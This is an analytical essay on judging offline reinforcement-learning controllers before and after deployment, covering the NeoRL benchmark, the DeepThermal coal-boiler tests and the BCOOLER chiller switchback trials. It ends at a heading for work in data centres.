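The 2021 selection test used a simulated two-legged walking robot, not the industrial task. For each of nine logs (three qualities, each in three sizes), Qin and colleagues saved controllers throughout training from every method and setting they had tried. They used FQE to rank the many controllers saved in the second half of training, then ran those controllers in the simulator to find the true ranking.

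NeoRL scores FQE's ranking of the controllers in two ways. The rank correlation compares the whole ranking with the ranking by real performance. It is 1 if the two agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if FQE's ranking is random. The top-choice score is the real performance of the controller that FQE ranked first, on a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. A random pick would, on average, get the mean score of all the candidates.

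The table averages the published results over the three log qualities.

| Runs in the log | Rank correlation | FQE's first choice | Best of FQE's top five | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| About 1,000 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| About 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| All nine logs | −0.005 | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.430 |

The controller FQE ranked first did worse than a random pick on all nine logs. Even trying FQE's top five on the real system and keeping the best would have done worse on average than one random pick.

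More data improved the rank correlation but not the first choice. This is possible because the rank correlation gives no special weight to the top of the list. If an estimator puts ten controllers in the right order except that it places the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.45. An engineer who installs the first choice gets the worst controller. (The candidates also differed between log sizes, because Qin and colleagues trained them on those logs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of more data on FQE.)

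If FQE's errors had been unrelated to real performance, its first choice would have scored about 0.43 on average. A score of 0.091 means that some of the worst controllers received the highest estimates. This probably happened because poor controllers often choose actions far from those in the log, where FQE has to extrapolate and can badly overestimate their value.

The 2021 test also averaged the predictions over states from the whole log instead of the starting states. This measures how well a candidate would do if it took over from the logged controller at a random moment. That may be a reasonable measure for a plant that never stops, but it isn't quite the same as the total reward over a run, which determined the true ranking. The 2022 version used starting states.

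### Adding importance sampling and more tasks

In the 2022 version, Qin and colleagues compared FQE with weighted importance sampling on 52 tasks, nine of them industrial. They ran each estimator on the separate test logs to choose one controller per training method, then ranked the methods by how well the chosen controllers actually performed. The ranking also included the logged controller without its added noise. The table shows average ranks among ten entries, where 1 is best.

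| Entry | Chosen by real performance | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of the logged controller | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Logged controller without noise | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |

Conservative Q-learning trains a controller while lowering the predicted value of actions that the log doesn't support. It did far better than imitation when the researchers could choose its settings by real performance. When they had to choose using the log, it did worse than both imitation and the controller already in use, because neither estimator could reliably identify the good controllers it had produced. Part of conservative Q-learning's lead in the first column may come from having more settings to choose from, an advantage that Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

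These averages combine the industrial task with robots, trading and sales promotion, so they don't measure how well either estimator ranked industrial controllers. The 2021 training results give an idea of how much the choice of controller mattered. In the set of about 100 runs from the medium-quality controller, the logged controller's average total reward was −283,121. The best learned controller's total was 23% closer to zero and the worst's was 45% further from it, even though the researchers had chosen each method's settings by real performance.

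Qin and colleagues describe failures in which candidates with similarly poor real performance received very different estimates, and others in which candidates with very different performance received similar estimates. They suggest that the estimators try to predict each candidate's value, which is hard when the log covers few states and actions, whereas choosing a controller requires only ranking them correctly. They propose methods that learn to compare candidates directly.

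### A low prediction error and a poor controller

Besides ranking finished controllers, Qin and colleagues trained some in a simulator learned from the log. For the simulator, they fitted several models of how the state changes and kept the one with the lowest mean squared error on the test log. Nothing in the training kept the new controllers close to the one that produced the log.

It beat simple imitation on only 15 of the 51 tasks in the 2021 version. On several robot tasks it did about as badly as a controller that acts at random. Qin and colleagues attribute this to *model exploitation*, where training finds actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. When they added a penalty for departing from the logged controller, the method became competitive on most tasks.

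The industrial task was an exception, because the unrestricted controller beat imitation on seven of the nine industrial logs. One of the two versions was the best learned controller on eight of them. But MOPO, another method that uses learned models and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, did worse than random actions on eight of the nine. The 2022 version of the paper also reports poor industrial results for MOPO and another model-based method, and suggests that squared error alone may be an inadequate criterion for such models.

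Mean squared error on logged actions is a weak test because it weights each kind of situation by how often the logged controller met it. Suppose a turbine ran at normal speed in 99% of the logged hours and at high speed in 1%. One model is typically off by 1 unit at normal speed and 2 at high speed, so its mean squared error is 1.03. Another is off by 0.5 at normal speed and 8 at high speed, so its mean squared error is 0.89. Choosing the lower error selects the second model, but its predictions are four times as far off for a candidate controller that always runs at high speed. If the log contained no high-speed hours, the models' errors at high speed wouldn't affect the comparison.

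The separate test log doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from a controller of similar quality to those that produced the training log. Testing on it can show that a model has memorized its training data, but gives little evidence about actions that none of these controllers takes.

### Newer benchmarks and estimators

Recent studies often use only part of NeoRL. For example, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning (2026)* follows earlier work in using only the three robot environments, with 1,000 runs each. Such results show how well a training method works on narrow robot data, but they provide no evidence about the industrial task.

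Gao and colleagues published a successor, NeoRL-2, in 2025. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), it has seven datasets, with tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and health care. It adds pronounced delays and outside disturbances, and the logs are again limited in size and coverage. The method proposed in the 2026 paper had the best result on four of the seven datasets. This result compares training methods, so engineers would still need a way to choose which of a method's controllers to install.

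Estimators can do much better on easier problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared seven estimators on a simulated programme of home visits to families, with five states and two actions. The logged controller took each action at least 20% of the time in every state. With 2,000 logged runs of 16 steps, the direct method, which amounts to FQE in a problem this small, had a typical error of 0.11, compared with 0.37 for the doubly robust estimate and 1.56 for ordinary importance sampling.

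Rawat also tested the direct method with a deliberately wrong model. With 500 runs, its typical error rose from 0.21 to 0.41. Most of that error was bias, which more data wouldn't remove. The method was still more accurate than the doubly robust estimate, which had an error of 0.76 with the same number of runs, even with a correct model and correct probabilities. A biased estimate can therefore be the better choice for a small log, but its advantage shrinks as the log grows.

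FQE did much worse when the logs were very small. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) tested it on four kinds of simulated problem, with 4 to 160 runs per log. They compared it with their own method, InCOPE, a neural network that they train in advance on many artificial problems with known answers. Given a new log and a candidate, the network predicts the candidate's value without further training. The table shows average absolute errors, which are comparable only within a column.

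| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Learned model | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE, trained for each domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

InCOPE had the lowest error in all four domains, but its accuracy depends on the artificial problems. When Yu and colleagues replaced most of the rewards in those problems with random numbers, the error more than doubled in every domain and rose more than fivefold in two. Training such a network for a plant would require a collection of simulated plants with realistic rewards.

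The network can also rely heavily on this earlier training, so an engineer could get an estimate that looks accurate but mostly reflects the simulated plants rather than the real one. Yu and colleagues trained a version that received the candidate and the basic problem description but no information from the log. Its error was only 3% higher than the full version's on grid navigation (0.81 against 0.79), but more than three times as high on vehicle dispatch.

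Yu and colleagues measured errors in value, not in ranking, and all their problems have a limited number of states and actions. The industrial benchmark has continuous readings and settings, so the method would need changes before anyone could test it there.

### When a ranking is likely to be right

Good coverage is the main condition. Rawat's log contained both actions in every state, and there were only ten state-action combinations to learn. An industrial log from one deterministic controller doesn't provide good coverage for any candidate that chooses substantially different actions.

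The differences between candidates also have to be larger than the differences between their estimation errors. Chen and colleagues' ten imitators had similar errors, but NeoRL's candidates came from several training methods and ranged from good to useless, so their errors could differ much more.

Removing poor candidates before the ranking should therefore help, as Qin and colleagues suggest. In the walking test, leaving out candidates from the first half of training raised the score of FQE's first choice from 0.048 to 0.091. That was still far below the score of a random pick, so a plant would need a stricter filter, such as Sachdeva and colleagues' limit on actions outside the log.

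The ranking must include the controller that the plant already uses, and the log's average reward can understate that controller's performance because the logged actions include noise. On the high-quality walking logs, the noise reduced the average total reward from 3,550 to 2,936. A candidate with an average total of 3,200 would beat the log's average but perform worse than the existing controller without noise. In the 2021 results, controllers trained in a learned model and kept close to the logged controller beat the log's average on 78% of tasks, but beat the noise-free controller on only 65%.

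## Coal-fired boilers: a reward made of efficiency and emissions figures

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021; final version 2022) trained controllers on the logs of working coal-fired boilers, whereas NeoRL's industrial task was a simulation. Operators at four Chinese power stations used the controllers' recommendations.

In these boilers, mills grind coal to powder, and blowers inject it with air at 20 to 48 points around the furnace. The heat makes steam for a turbine. Too little air leaves fuel unburnt, and too much carries heat up the chimney. Each log covers one or two years, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds containing about 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 control settings. The log includes what the operators did but not how probable each choice was.

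Zhan and colleagues report no offline estimate of their controllers' value, and went from training to tests in the plants. A team that wanted such an estimate would probably start from the same reward and learned boiler model, so the weaknesses of both matter for evaluation too.

### The reward and the limits

```
reward = 0.8 · combustion efficiency + 0.2 · reduction in nitrogen oxides
```

The reward combines efficiency with emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that form in the flame. Efficiency gets the larger weight because it is the main concern of many power plants. Limits on load, furnace pressure and temperature are handled outside the reward. Breaking a limit adds a penalty, and training has to keep the expected total penalty below a threshold. To do this, training gives the penalty its own weight in the training objective and raises that weight for as long as the controller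 exceeds the threshold.

The paper doesn't give the units for efficiency and NOx, so the weights alone don't show how much each term contributes to the reward. In one test, efficiency rose by 0.65 percentage points and NOx fell by 9.85 mg per cubic metre. If the reward uses these units, efficiency adds 0.52 and NOx adds 1.97, so the term with the smaller weight contributes most of the improvement. If the engineers instead divide each change by a typical range, say 4 points for efficiency and 100 mg per cubic metre for NOx, efficiency contributes 87% of the improvement.

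### A learned boiler with two safeguards

The boiler model is a neural network with three blocks, for grinding, burning and steam. Each block passes information to the next, following the path of coal and heat through the plant. The model predicts the next readings, the reward and the costs, and training combines these predictions with real records.

The accuracy figures published for *DeepThermal* are hard to interpret. As with Counter-Dyna, the mean absolute error (0.00155) is larger than the root mean squared error (0.000654), which is impossible if both are calculated from the same errors. Zhan's February 2021 preprint gives the mean absolute error as 0.0155. Neither version reports the error for settings that operators rarely used.

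Two safeguards limit the damage from wrong predictions. The first discards predictions that change sharply when the input changes slightly. The software repeats each prediction several times, adding small random noise to the readings and settings, and leaves the prediction out of training if the variance exceeds a threshold. Zhan and colleagues set this threshold at a percentile of the variances in the log. A threshold at the 70th percentile, for example, would also reject 30% of the logged situations.

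This test can catch a model that makes erratic predictions, but smooth predictions can also be wrong. The linear model of the heated room assumes that hot water warms the room equally well at every temperature. It responds to noise in the same way everywhere, so the test can't single out its bad predictions for water at 60 °C. The test can also discard correct predictions where the real boiler responds sharply, such as near the point where air runs short.

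The second safeguard reduces the reward in sparsely logged regions. Another neural network estimates how common each combination of readings and settings is in the log. Below a density threshold, the reward shrinks:

```
new reward = reward / (1 + κ · (threshold − density))
```

The paper's tests on simulated robots used κ = 5. At that value, a combination 0.2 below the threshold loses half its reward. The reward doesn't change for combinations above the threshold.

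The effect of this penalty depends on how the reward is scaled. Suppose efficiency enters as a raw percentage, so that term contributes 74.4 for a boiler at 93%. A gain of 0.65 points adds 0.52, but a 1% penalty removes about 0.75, so the controller would reject the gain. If the engineers rescale efficiency so that 90% counts as 0 and 94% as 1, the same gain adds 0.13 and the same penalty removes 0.007.

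The formula also works only for positive rewards, which Zhan and colleagues assume. In the invented tank example, it would change a reward of −11 to −5.5, making an unfamiliar breach look better. *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization* (Feng, 2022), a Siemens study, avoids this by shrinking positive rewards and making negative ones more negative.

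Feng trains several models on the same log and bases the penalty on how much they disagree. The disagreement grows as a proposed action moves away from the logged data, but Feng found that it starts to fall again beyond some distance. A penalty based on disagreement alone could therefore be too small for the actions furthest from the data. Feng adds a second rule, which assigns a very low reward whenever the predicted results are too widely spread.

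All these thresholds need tuning. On the robot tasks, a looser noise threshold worked better when the log was varied, and a stricter one worked better when it was narrow. Zhan and colleagues could check this in the robot simulator, but a power station would have no such check.

Other methods apply the caution while the controller is running. Durkin and colleagues' method chooses each action by maximising its predicted value minus penalties for leaving the range of past operation and for abrupt changes. On a simulated reactor and a simulated paper machine, its average result beat the best run in the historical data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* adjusts the trained controller's proposed actions without changing the controller itself. A second network learns to score each action in the current state, with lower scores being better, and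 the proposed action is moved towards a lower score. The score is convex in the action, so it has no false minima. The tests used a simulated polymer reactor.

### What caution leaves untouched

These penalties apply to predictions about unfamiliar actions. They keep a controller from being credited with rewards the plant would not produce where the log has little data, and they limit the build-up of model errors that made the heated-room simulation drift. None of them is a test of whether the reward formula is right. Feng assumes that the reward function is known.

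In the invented tank, the analyser misses most breaches when air is low and load is high, and this combination makes up 10% of the log. With a density threshold at the 10th percentile or lower, the combination gets no penalty, so training still produces candidate A. A higher threshold would penalise the combination for being rare, but it would do so even if the breach records were complete.

A cautious estimate of a candidate controller's value therefore guards against overestimating the proxy reward, but not against errors in the reward formula. If operators have often run a boiler in a way that the formula overrates, the logs contain plenty of data on it, and the safeguards treat it as safe. How well cautious training works with a wrong reward has to be tested experimentally.

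### Efficiency from heat losses

Dividing the heat in the steam by the heat in the coal gives a boiler's efficiency directly, but a 1% error in that ratio changes a 90% efficiency by 0.9 percentage points. Engineers often add up the heat losses as percentages of the heat in the coal instead, then subtract the total from 100%. If losses total 10%, a 1% error in that total changes the result by only 0.1 percentage points. However, this method counts any omitted loss as useful heat.

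In *Online calculation of coal-fired boiler combustion efficiency based on machine learning*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculate efficiency for a 1,000 MW coal-fired unit by subtracting the heat in the flue gas, the heat lost through the boiler's walls, and the energy in carbon left in the ash. Their formula has no term for carbon monoxide, which forms when carbon burns with too little air and still contains usable energy.

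The ash term relies on tests of the carbon in the ash, which plants run only a few times a day. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore applied each result to nearby times and trained a neural network to predict the carbon content from other readings. About 7% of the test samples were far from the predictions, which they attribute to applying the results beyond the times of the tests. They also removed more than half of their records because the boiler wasn't running steadily. A new controller changes the settings, so some of the efficiency figures used to judge it will come from unsteady periods like these.

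Simplified methods explicitly leave out the loss from incomplete combustion. Natural Resources Canada's *Stack losses general methodology*, for gas and oil boilers, assumes that carbon monoxide is zero and that all the carbon burns, because the largest amount of carbon monoxide allowed by emissions rules hardly affects efficiency. A simplified method from the California Air Resources Board also treats the loss as negligible. This is reasonable for a boiler that meets the rules, but a controller trained on the formula gets no reward for keeping carbon monoxide low.

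Even the oxygen reading can distort the result. Many formulas need the oxygen share in dry flue gas, but according to *Research on Calculation Model of Relationship between Wet Basis and Dry Basis*, power plants measure it in wet gas and commonly use that figure without converting it. If the gas is 10% water vapour, an oxygen share of 5% in dry gas reads as 4.5%. The calculation therefore underestimates the air the boiler used and the heat lost in the flue gas. Wetter coal makes this error larger, so a new delivery of it could slightly raise the calculated efficiency even if the boiler ran no better.

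### A boiler with too little air

Suppose a plant leaves carbon monoxide out of its efficiency calculation, and a candidate controller lowers the oxygen in the flue gas from 5% to 3.5%. The air supply is roughly proportional to 21 ÷ (21 − oxygen), so it falls by about 9%, and so does the flue-gas loss if the exhaust temperature stays the same. But carbon monoxide rises from 100 to 2,000 parts per million, and each additional 100 parts per million lowers efficiency by about 0.04 points, a plausible figure for hard coal.

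| | 5% oxygen | 3.5% oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Flue-gas loss | 5.00 | 4.57 |
| Other counted losses | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Calculated efficiency** | 93.00 | 93.43 |
| Carbon monoxide loss, not counted | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| **Real efficiency** | 92.96 | 92.63 |

Calculated efficiency rises by 0.43 points, while real efficiency falls by 0.33. The real change turns negative once carbon monoxide passes about 1,200 parts per million. Less air usually also lowers NOx, so both terms of a reward like DeepThermal's would improve. If operators had often run the boiler at 3.5% oxygen, a sound offline estimate would confirm the gain in reward, as it did for candidate A.

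Nobody has reported this at the four DeepThermal plants. Zhan and colleagues don't say how they calculate efficiency, and their formula may include carbon monoxide. They give only examples of their limits, so carbon monoxide may also be among those.

### An hour of following the recommendations

In the plant tests, an operator adjusted the boiler as the controller recommended for 60 to 90 minutes, or just over two hours in one run. Zhan and colleagues compared efficiency with its starting value. They ran tests at all four stations and published figures for two, Nanning and Langfang.

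| Station and load | Largest rise in efficiency (points) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning, 270 MW | 0.52 | NOx roughly stable |
| Nanning, 290 MW | 0.31 | NOx roughly stable |
| Nanning, 310 MW | 0.48 | NOx roughly stable |
| Langfang, 200 MW | 0.65 | NOx from 128 to 119 mg/m³, exhaust gas 8.6 °C cooler |
| Langfang, 250 MW | 0.56 | NOx and oxygen roughly stable, exhaust gas 9.8 °C cooler |
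| Langfang, 300 MW | 0.51 | Carbon in the ash from 0.56% to 0.38% |

Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half-point gain in efficiency would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The runs also show that operators could follow the recommendations on a real boiler without reported safety problems, which no offline estimate can show.

The six runs are much weaker evidence of how large the gain was, partly because the published figure is the largest rise. Suppose a boiler's true efficiency doesn't change for an hour, but the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the team takes a starting reading and then one every five minutes, the highest of the 12 later readings will exceed the first by 0.24 points on average. Six such runs would all show a rise about 62% of the time. If the team starts when the reading is 0.15 points below normal, the average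 rise increases to 0.39 points.

Conditions can also drift during the hour. *Calculation and analysis of thermal efficiency for circulating fluidized bed boilers* found that both load and soot-blowing affect the calculated efficiency. Soot-blowing cleans deposits off the boiler's tubes, so the tubes absorb more heat and the exhaust is cooler. Testing at a set load controls for load, but Zhan and colleagues don't mention soot-blowing, and the coal may also change.

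During a test, the operator pays close attention to the boiler, probably with the system's developers watching, and some of the gain might have come from that attention alone. A fair comparison would include similar hours in which an equally attentive operator worked without the recommendations, preferably with the two kinds of hours in random order. Some chiller plants have run trials that come closer to this by alternating the old and new controllers.

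### The supporting measurements

Zhan and colleagues also report that the carbon in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the temperature of the exhaust gas all fell in the Nanning runs, which they call clear evidence of better combustion.

Lower oxygen and exhaust temperature are weak confirmation that efficiency improved, because the heat-loss formula normally uses both and the calculated efficiency rises automatically when they fall. A boiler with too little air would also show lower oxygen.

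Cooler exhaust probably explains much of the gain at Langfang. If the flue-gas loss is 5 points when the exhaust is 110 °C hotter than the incoming air, each degree of cooling saves about 0.045 points. The cooler exhaust would then account for about 0.39 of the 0.65 points gained at 200 MW and 0.45 of the 0.56 at 250 MW. This is a real saving if the controller lowered the exhaust temperature, but soot-blowing could also have lowered it.

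Carbon in the ash is better evidence. *Study on the Influence of Oxygen Content on Boiler Combustion* examined a 1,000 MW boiler at low load and found that raising the oxygen from 5.6% to 6.0% clearly reduced the carbon in the ash and somewhat increased NOx. Cutting the air too far should therefore raise the ash carbon, but the ash carbon fell at Nanning. The oxygen there was also high, at roughly 6.5 to 7.5% on the preprint's charts, so the boiler probably had more air than it needed. The oxygen hardly changed at Langfang's 250 MW setting, so less air can't explain the gain there.

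This makes the carbon monoxide problem fairly unlikely in these runs but doesn't rule it out, because an average oxygen reading can hide a shortage at individual burners. It would also help to know whether an instrument measured the ash carbon throughout each run or a model estimated it from the other readings. An estimate would be no more independent than the readings it was based on.

The ash carbon is also weak evidence for the size of the gain. If ash makes up 20% of the coal and the coal contains 25 MJ/kg, the fall from 0.56% to 0.38% at Langfang would raise efficiency by about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.51 reported for that run. A direct carbon monoxide reading, or coal consumption per unit of electricity over several weeks, would be a stronger check.

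### After the first tests

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal among real deployments and repeats the Nanning figures. No later results from the four stations appear to be public. Zhan's later industrial work includes *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

The short tests would provide little evidence about later controllers, because Zhan and colleagues designed the system to be retrained on new records every few months as equipment wears. Each retrained controller is a new policy to evaluate. The new records should cover the recommended settings better, since operators will have been using them, but any error in the efficiency formula would carry over.

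## Chiller plants: from offline predictions to alternating-day trials

DeepThermal's published tests compared each boiler with its condition an hour or two earlier. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, made a longer and fairer comparison on two commercial cooling plants. They also describe how their models trained on plant logs initially went wrong.

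One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In such a plant, refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, which circulates through the buildings and returns warmer. A second loop of water carries the heat to cooling towers outside. The logged controller was a fixed set of rules for which machines to run and at what settings. Every five minutes, the candidate, BCOOLER, could change up to 12 settings, such as the chilled-water temperature and the number of pumps running.

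### A reward that counts only energy

The reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the plant's energy use, so switching everything off would give the highest reward. Only the constraints account for comfort and safety. There are 59 on the settings and 24 on the resulting readings, such as an upper limit on the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to obtain a penalty value for each kind of violation. Limits are easier to state than penalty values, but they affect the controller differently. A penalty for discomfort stops the controller from saving more energy once the added penalty outweighs the saving. With only a limit, the controller can save energy by going right up to it, and any harm that no limit covers doesn't reduce its reward.

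Suppose the only limit on the chilled water is a maximum of 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the old rules always ran it at 42 °F. Warmer water lets the chillers use less energy but removes less moisture from the air. A candidate controller that runs at 45 °F through a humid week could leave the clinic damp without losing any reward. This problem wouldn't show up in the log, because the old rules never ran the water near the limit. The reward also leaves out the fans that blow air through the buildings, so any extra electricity they use because of the warmer water doesn't count either.

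The building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the first limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that were routine under the old rules. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the limits that were too strict. Relaxing a limit cannot lower the best score available under an energy-only reward, but it may raise it, so an offline estimate made under one list of limits may not hold for the next.

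### Fifteen minutes ahead

BCOOLER uses ten neural networks trained on the log. They take 50 readings and the 12 settings as inputs, and predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value each constrained reading will reach in that time. At each step, the software generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards those likely to break a limit. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of steps it explores instead, favouring promising combinations on which the networks disagree.

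The networks estimate the effect of changing one action and then following the logged controller, because the power recorded after noon depends on both the settings at noon and what the logged controller did at 12:05 and 12:10. Fitted Q evaluation instead assumes that the candidate controller also chooses the later actions.

Suppose a plant draws 500 kW, and reducing the flow of chilled water saves 30 kW for 15 minutes. The logged controller then makes up the missing cooling by using an extra 5 kW for 90 minutes. The saving and the extra use are both 7.5 kWh, so the change saves nothing overall, but the 15-minute prediction shows a 6% saving. A candidate that chose the lower flow at every step would seem to save 6% all day, while the building warmed up until some limit stopped it.

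Luo and colleagues chose a fixed look-ahead partly because building managers find it easier to understand than discounting. They also wanted to avoid the known problems of learning a new controller's value from logs, such as the exploding predictions in NeoRL. They handled some slower effects separately. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so deciding how many to run required looking further ahead, and they used hand-written rules for that decision.

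They also retrained the networks every day on data that included BCOOLER's own decisions. This made the logged behaviour reflected in the predictions more like the candidate's, but only after the candidate had started running the plant.

### A model that ignored the settings

The original logs covered less than a year under the fixed rules, and many settings hardly ever changed. When Luo and colleagues varied the settings in the networks' input, the predictions often didn't change, because the networks were predicting energy use from the other readings alone.

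The networks still fitted the log well, as did the heated-room equation with no heating term. But a controller can't use such a model to choose a setting, because the model makes the same prediction for every setting.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested how the predictions responded to changes in the settings. One test took a record with the chilled water at 42 °F, raised or lowered that setting by half a degree and left everything else unchanged. The engineers compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. They wrote a few dozen such expectations, based on their knowledge of cooling plants and on patterns in the logs. For instance, they expected two chillers to use more energy than one when the building needed little cooling, but less when it needed a lot. The average error across all the tests became the main criterion for deciding whether to install a new model.

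To improve the results, the team reduced the inputs from 176 available readings to 50 and gave different groups of predictions different inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still hadn't learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. These pumps use a lot of power, so the team tried training on BCOOLER's own records alone, even though the fixed rules had produced about ten times as many. Engineers who need to evaluate a candidate controller before it has run don't have such records.

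### What the tests can miss

Some of the expected responses came from the same logs as the model. Luo and colleagues compared records with similar weather and load, but under the old rules, other factors may also have determined whether a second chiller ran. If those factors also affected energy use, the model and the test could share the same error, and the model would pass.

Each test changes one setting at a time, but BCOOLER changes several together. For example, it often ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could do less work. The best balance between them depends on the weather, the load and how many machines are running. Twelve settings form 66 pairs, and a few dozen tests can't cover them all under every condition.

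An average can also hide one serious error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.2 on each of 30 tests, and another has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them and 2.0 on the last. The second model has the lower average error, 0.16, but a search through 100,000 combinations of settings is likely to find the ones whose energy use that model badly underestimates.

The tests are still clearly better than prediction error because they can reject a model whose predictions don't depend on the controls. But a model that passes every test could still lead to the choice of a controller that makes the clinic damp, because the tests check predictions, not the choice of reward or limits. Luo and colleagues also couldn't measure how much the tests improved the live results, because the trials were too short to run versions with and without each change.

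### Alternating days

In the live trials, BCOOLER and the fixed rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Over any two weeks, each controller runs once on every day of the week, in similar weather. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

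Statisticians call this design a *switchback*. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace it to studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows. They show that a simple switchback can be much less efficient when effects carry over from one period to the next. In the conditions they study, halving the error takes a trial about eight times as long, or about four times as long if the analysis drops a suitable stretch of data after each switch.

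Switching once a week would mean fewer handovers, but a three-month trial would then have only six or seven periods for each controller instead of about 45. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) warns that estimates are less precise when periods last longer than the carryover effect.

The paper gives no margin of error for either saving. If each day's energy use, after adjustment for weather and load, varied independently by about 10% around its average, 45 days per controller would give a margin of roughly ±4 percentage points. Both savings would then be clearly above zero, but the difference between the sites could be due to chance.

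The averaging method could also affect the headline figure. BCOOLER saved a larger share of energy when the load was low. Suppose it saves 15 of 100 kW in mild hours and 10 of 300 kW in hot hours, and three quarters of the hours are mild. The average of the hourly percentages is 12%, but total energy use falls by only 9%. The description of the method doesn't specify whether the averaged differences were percentages or amounts of energy.

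The trials took place between seasons, when the weather varied, which makes Luo and colleagues more confident that BCOOLER will work all year. By Hu and Wager's stricter standard, a switchback measures the effect under the conditions of the trial, and applying the result to other months requires further assumptions. The percentage saving was smaller in hot weather and at high loads, so a full summer might well lower it.

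The engineers had tuned the old rules before the trial, so the savings are relative to a better controller than many plants have.

### Heat left for the next day

A building stores heat in its air, walls and furniture, so the controller used one day can affect how much cooling is needed the next. Suppose both controllers would use 1,000 kWh a day if each ran permanently, but the candidate keeps the building slightly warmer. Each time the candidate takes over, the building absorbs heat that would have taken 60 kWh to remove, and the chillers have to remove it the next day under the old rules. Energy use is then about 940 kWh on the candidate's days and about 1,060 kWh on the other days, so the candidate appears to save 11% when it actually saves nothing.

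Dropping the first two hours of data after each handover removes part of this error, and how much depends on how fast the effect fades. Figures for a small simulated zone in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) imply that 37% of a disturbance remains after two hours. At that rate, the false saving in the example falls to about 5%. In a heavier building, where the effect takes three times as long to fade, the false saving is still about 9%.

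Comparing hours with similar loads probably protected Luo and colleagues' result better than the gap did. Plants usually calculate the load from the flow of chilled water and how much it warms up in the building. In that case, the heat left for the old rules counts as extra load, and the analysis compares those hours with BCOOLER hours at the same higher load, which removes most of the false saving.

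However, this adjustment makes it harder to notice when a controller supplies too little cooling. If the rooms stay too warm, the plant removes less heat, and those hours are counted in a lower load band, where their energy use looks normal. The evidence for comfort therefore has to come from how often each controller met the constraints. BCOOLER met them most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both broke some limits that the team later decided were too strict.

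BCOOLER also returned control to the old rules if it exceeded a limit by too much or couldn't find a permitted action. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they counted the hours when this happened. Leaving them out would overstate BCOOLER's performance, because these were the situations it handled worst.

### Sensors and machines that change

Alternating controllers by day works well when equipment changes slowly. Mineral scale and dirt make chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores their efficiency at once. Suppose cleaning cuts a plant's power from 500 to 475 kW. A model trained on older records would still predict 500 kW for the old rules, so a candidate that ran after the cleaning would seem to save 5% even if it controlled the plant no better. In an alternating trial, both controllers run the cleaned chillers, so the candidate doesn't get credit for the cleaning.

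If the candidate's decisions damage a compressor, the plant has to run with the damaged compressor the next day under the old rules, so the damage affects both controllers' results. Hu and Wager's analysis excludes effects that persist or accumulate in this way.

Faulty sensors can affect the two controllers differently even when they run on alternate days. At one point, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The limit of 45 °F applied to the supply thermometer, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues consider this a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor.

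That is right if the chiller's supply thermometer was reading too low. If it was off by 2 °F, the water was really at 47 °F and BCOOLER was exceeding the limit. The recorded temperatures and the energy saving would look the same whether or not the thermometer was accurate. If each extra degree saved 1.5% of the chillers' energy, the 2 °F error would produce a saving of 3%. Holding a calibrated thermometer at the supply pipe could show whether the readings were accurate.

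The candidate controller also changed during the trial. It was retrained daily, and engineers fixed software and several times changed the program that passed commands to the machines. The savings grew over time, which Luo and colleagues think could be due to more data, the software fixes or cooler autumn weather. Because the controller was being improved throughout the trial, the 9% and 13% savings can't be used to confirm an offline estimate for any single version of it.

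### Later work in data centres

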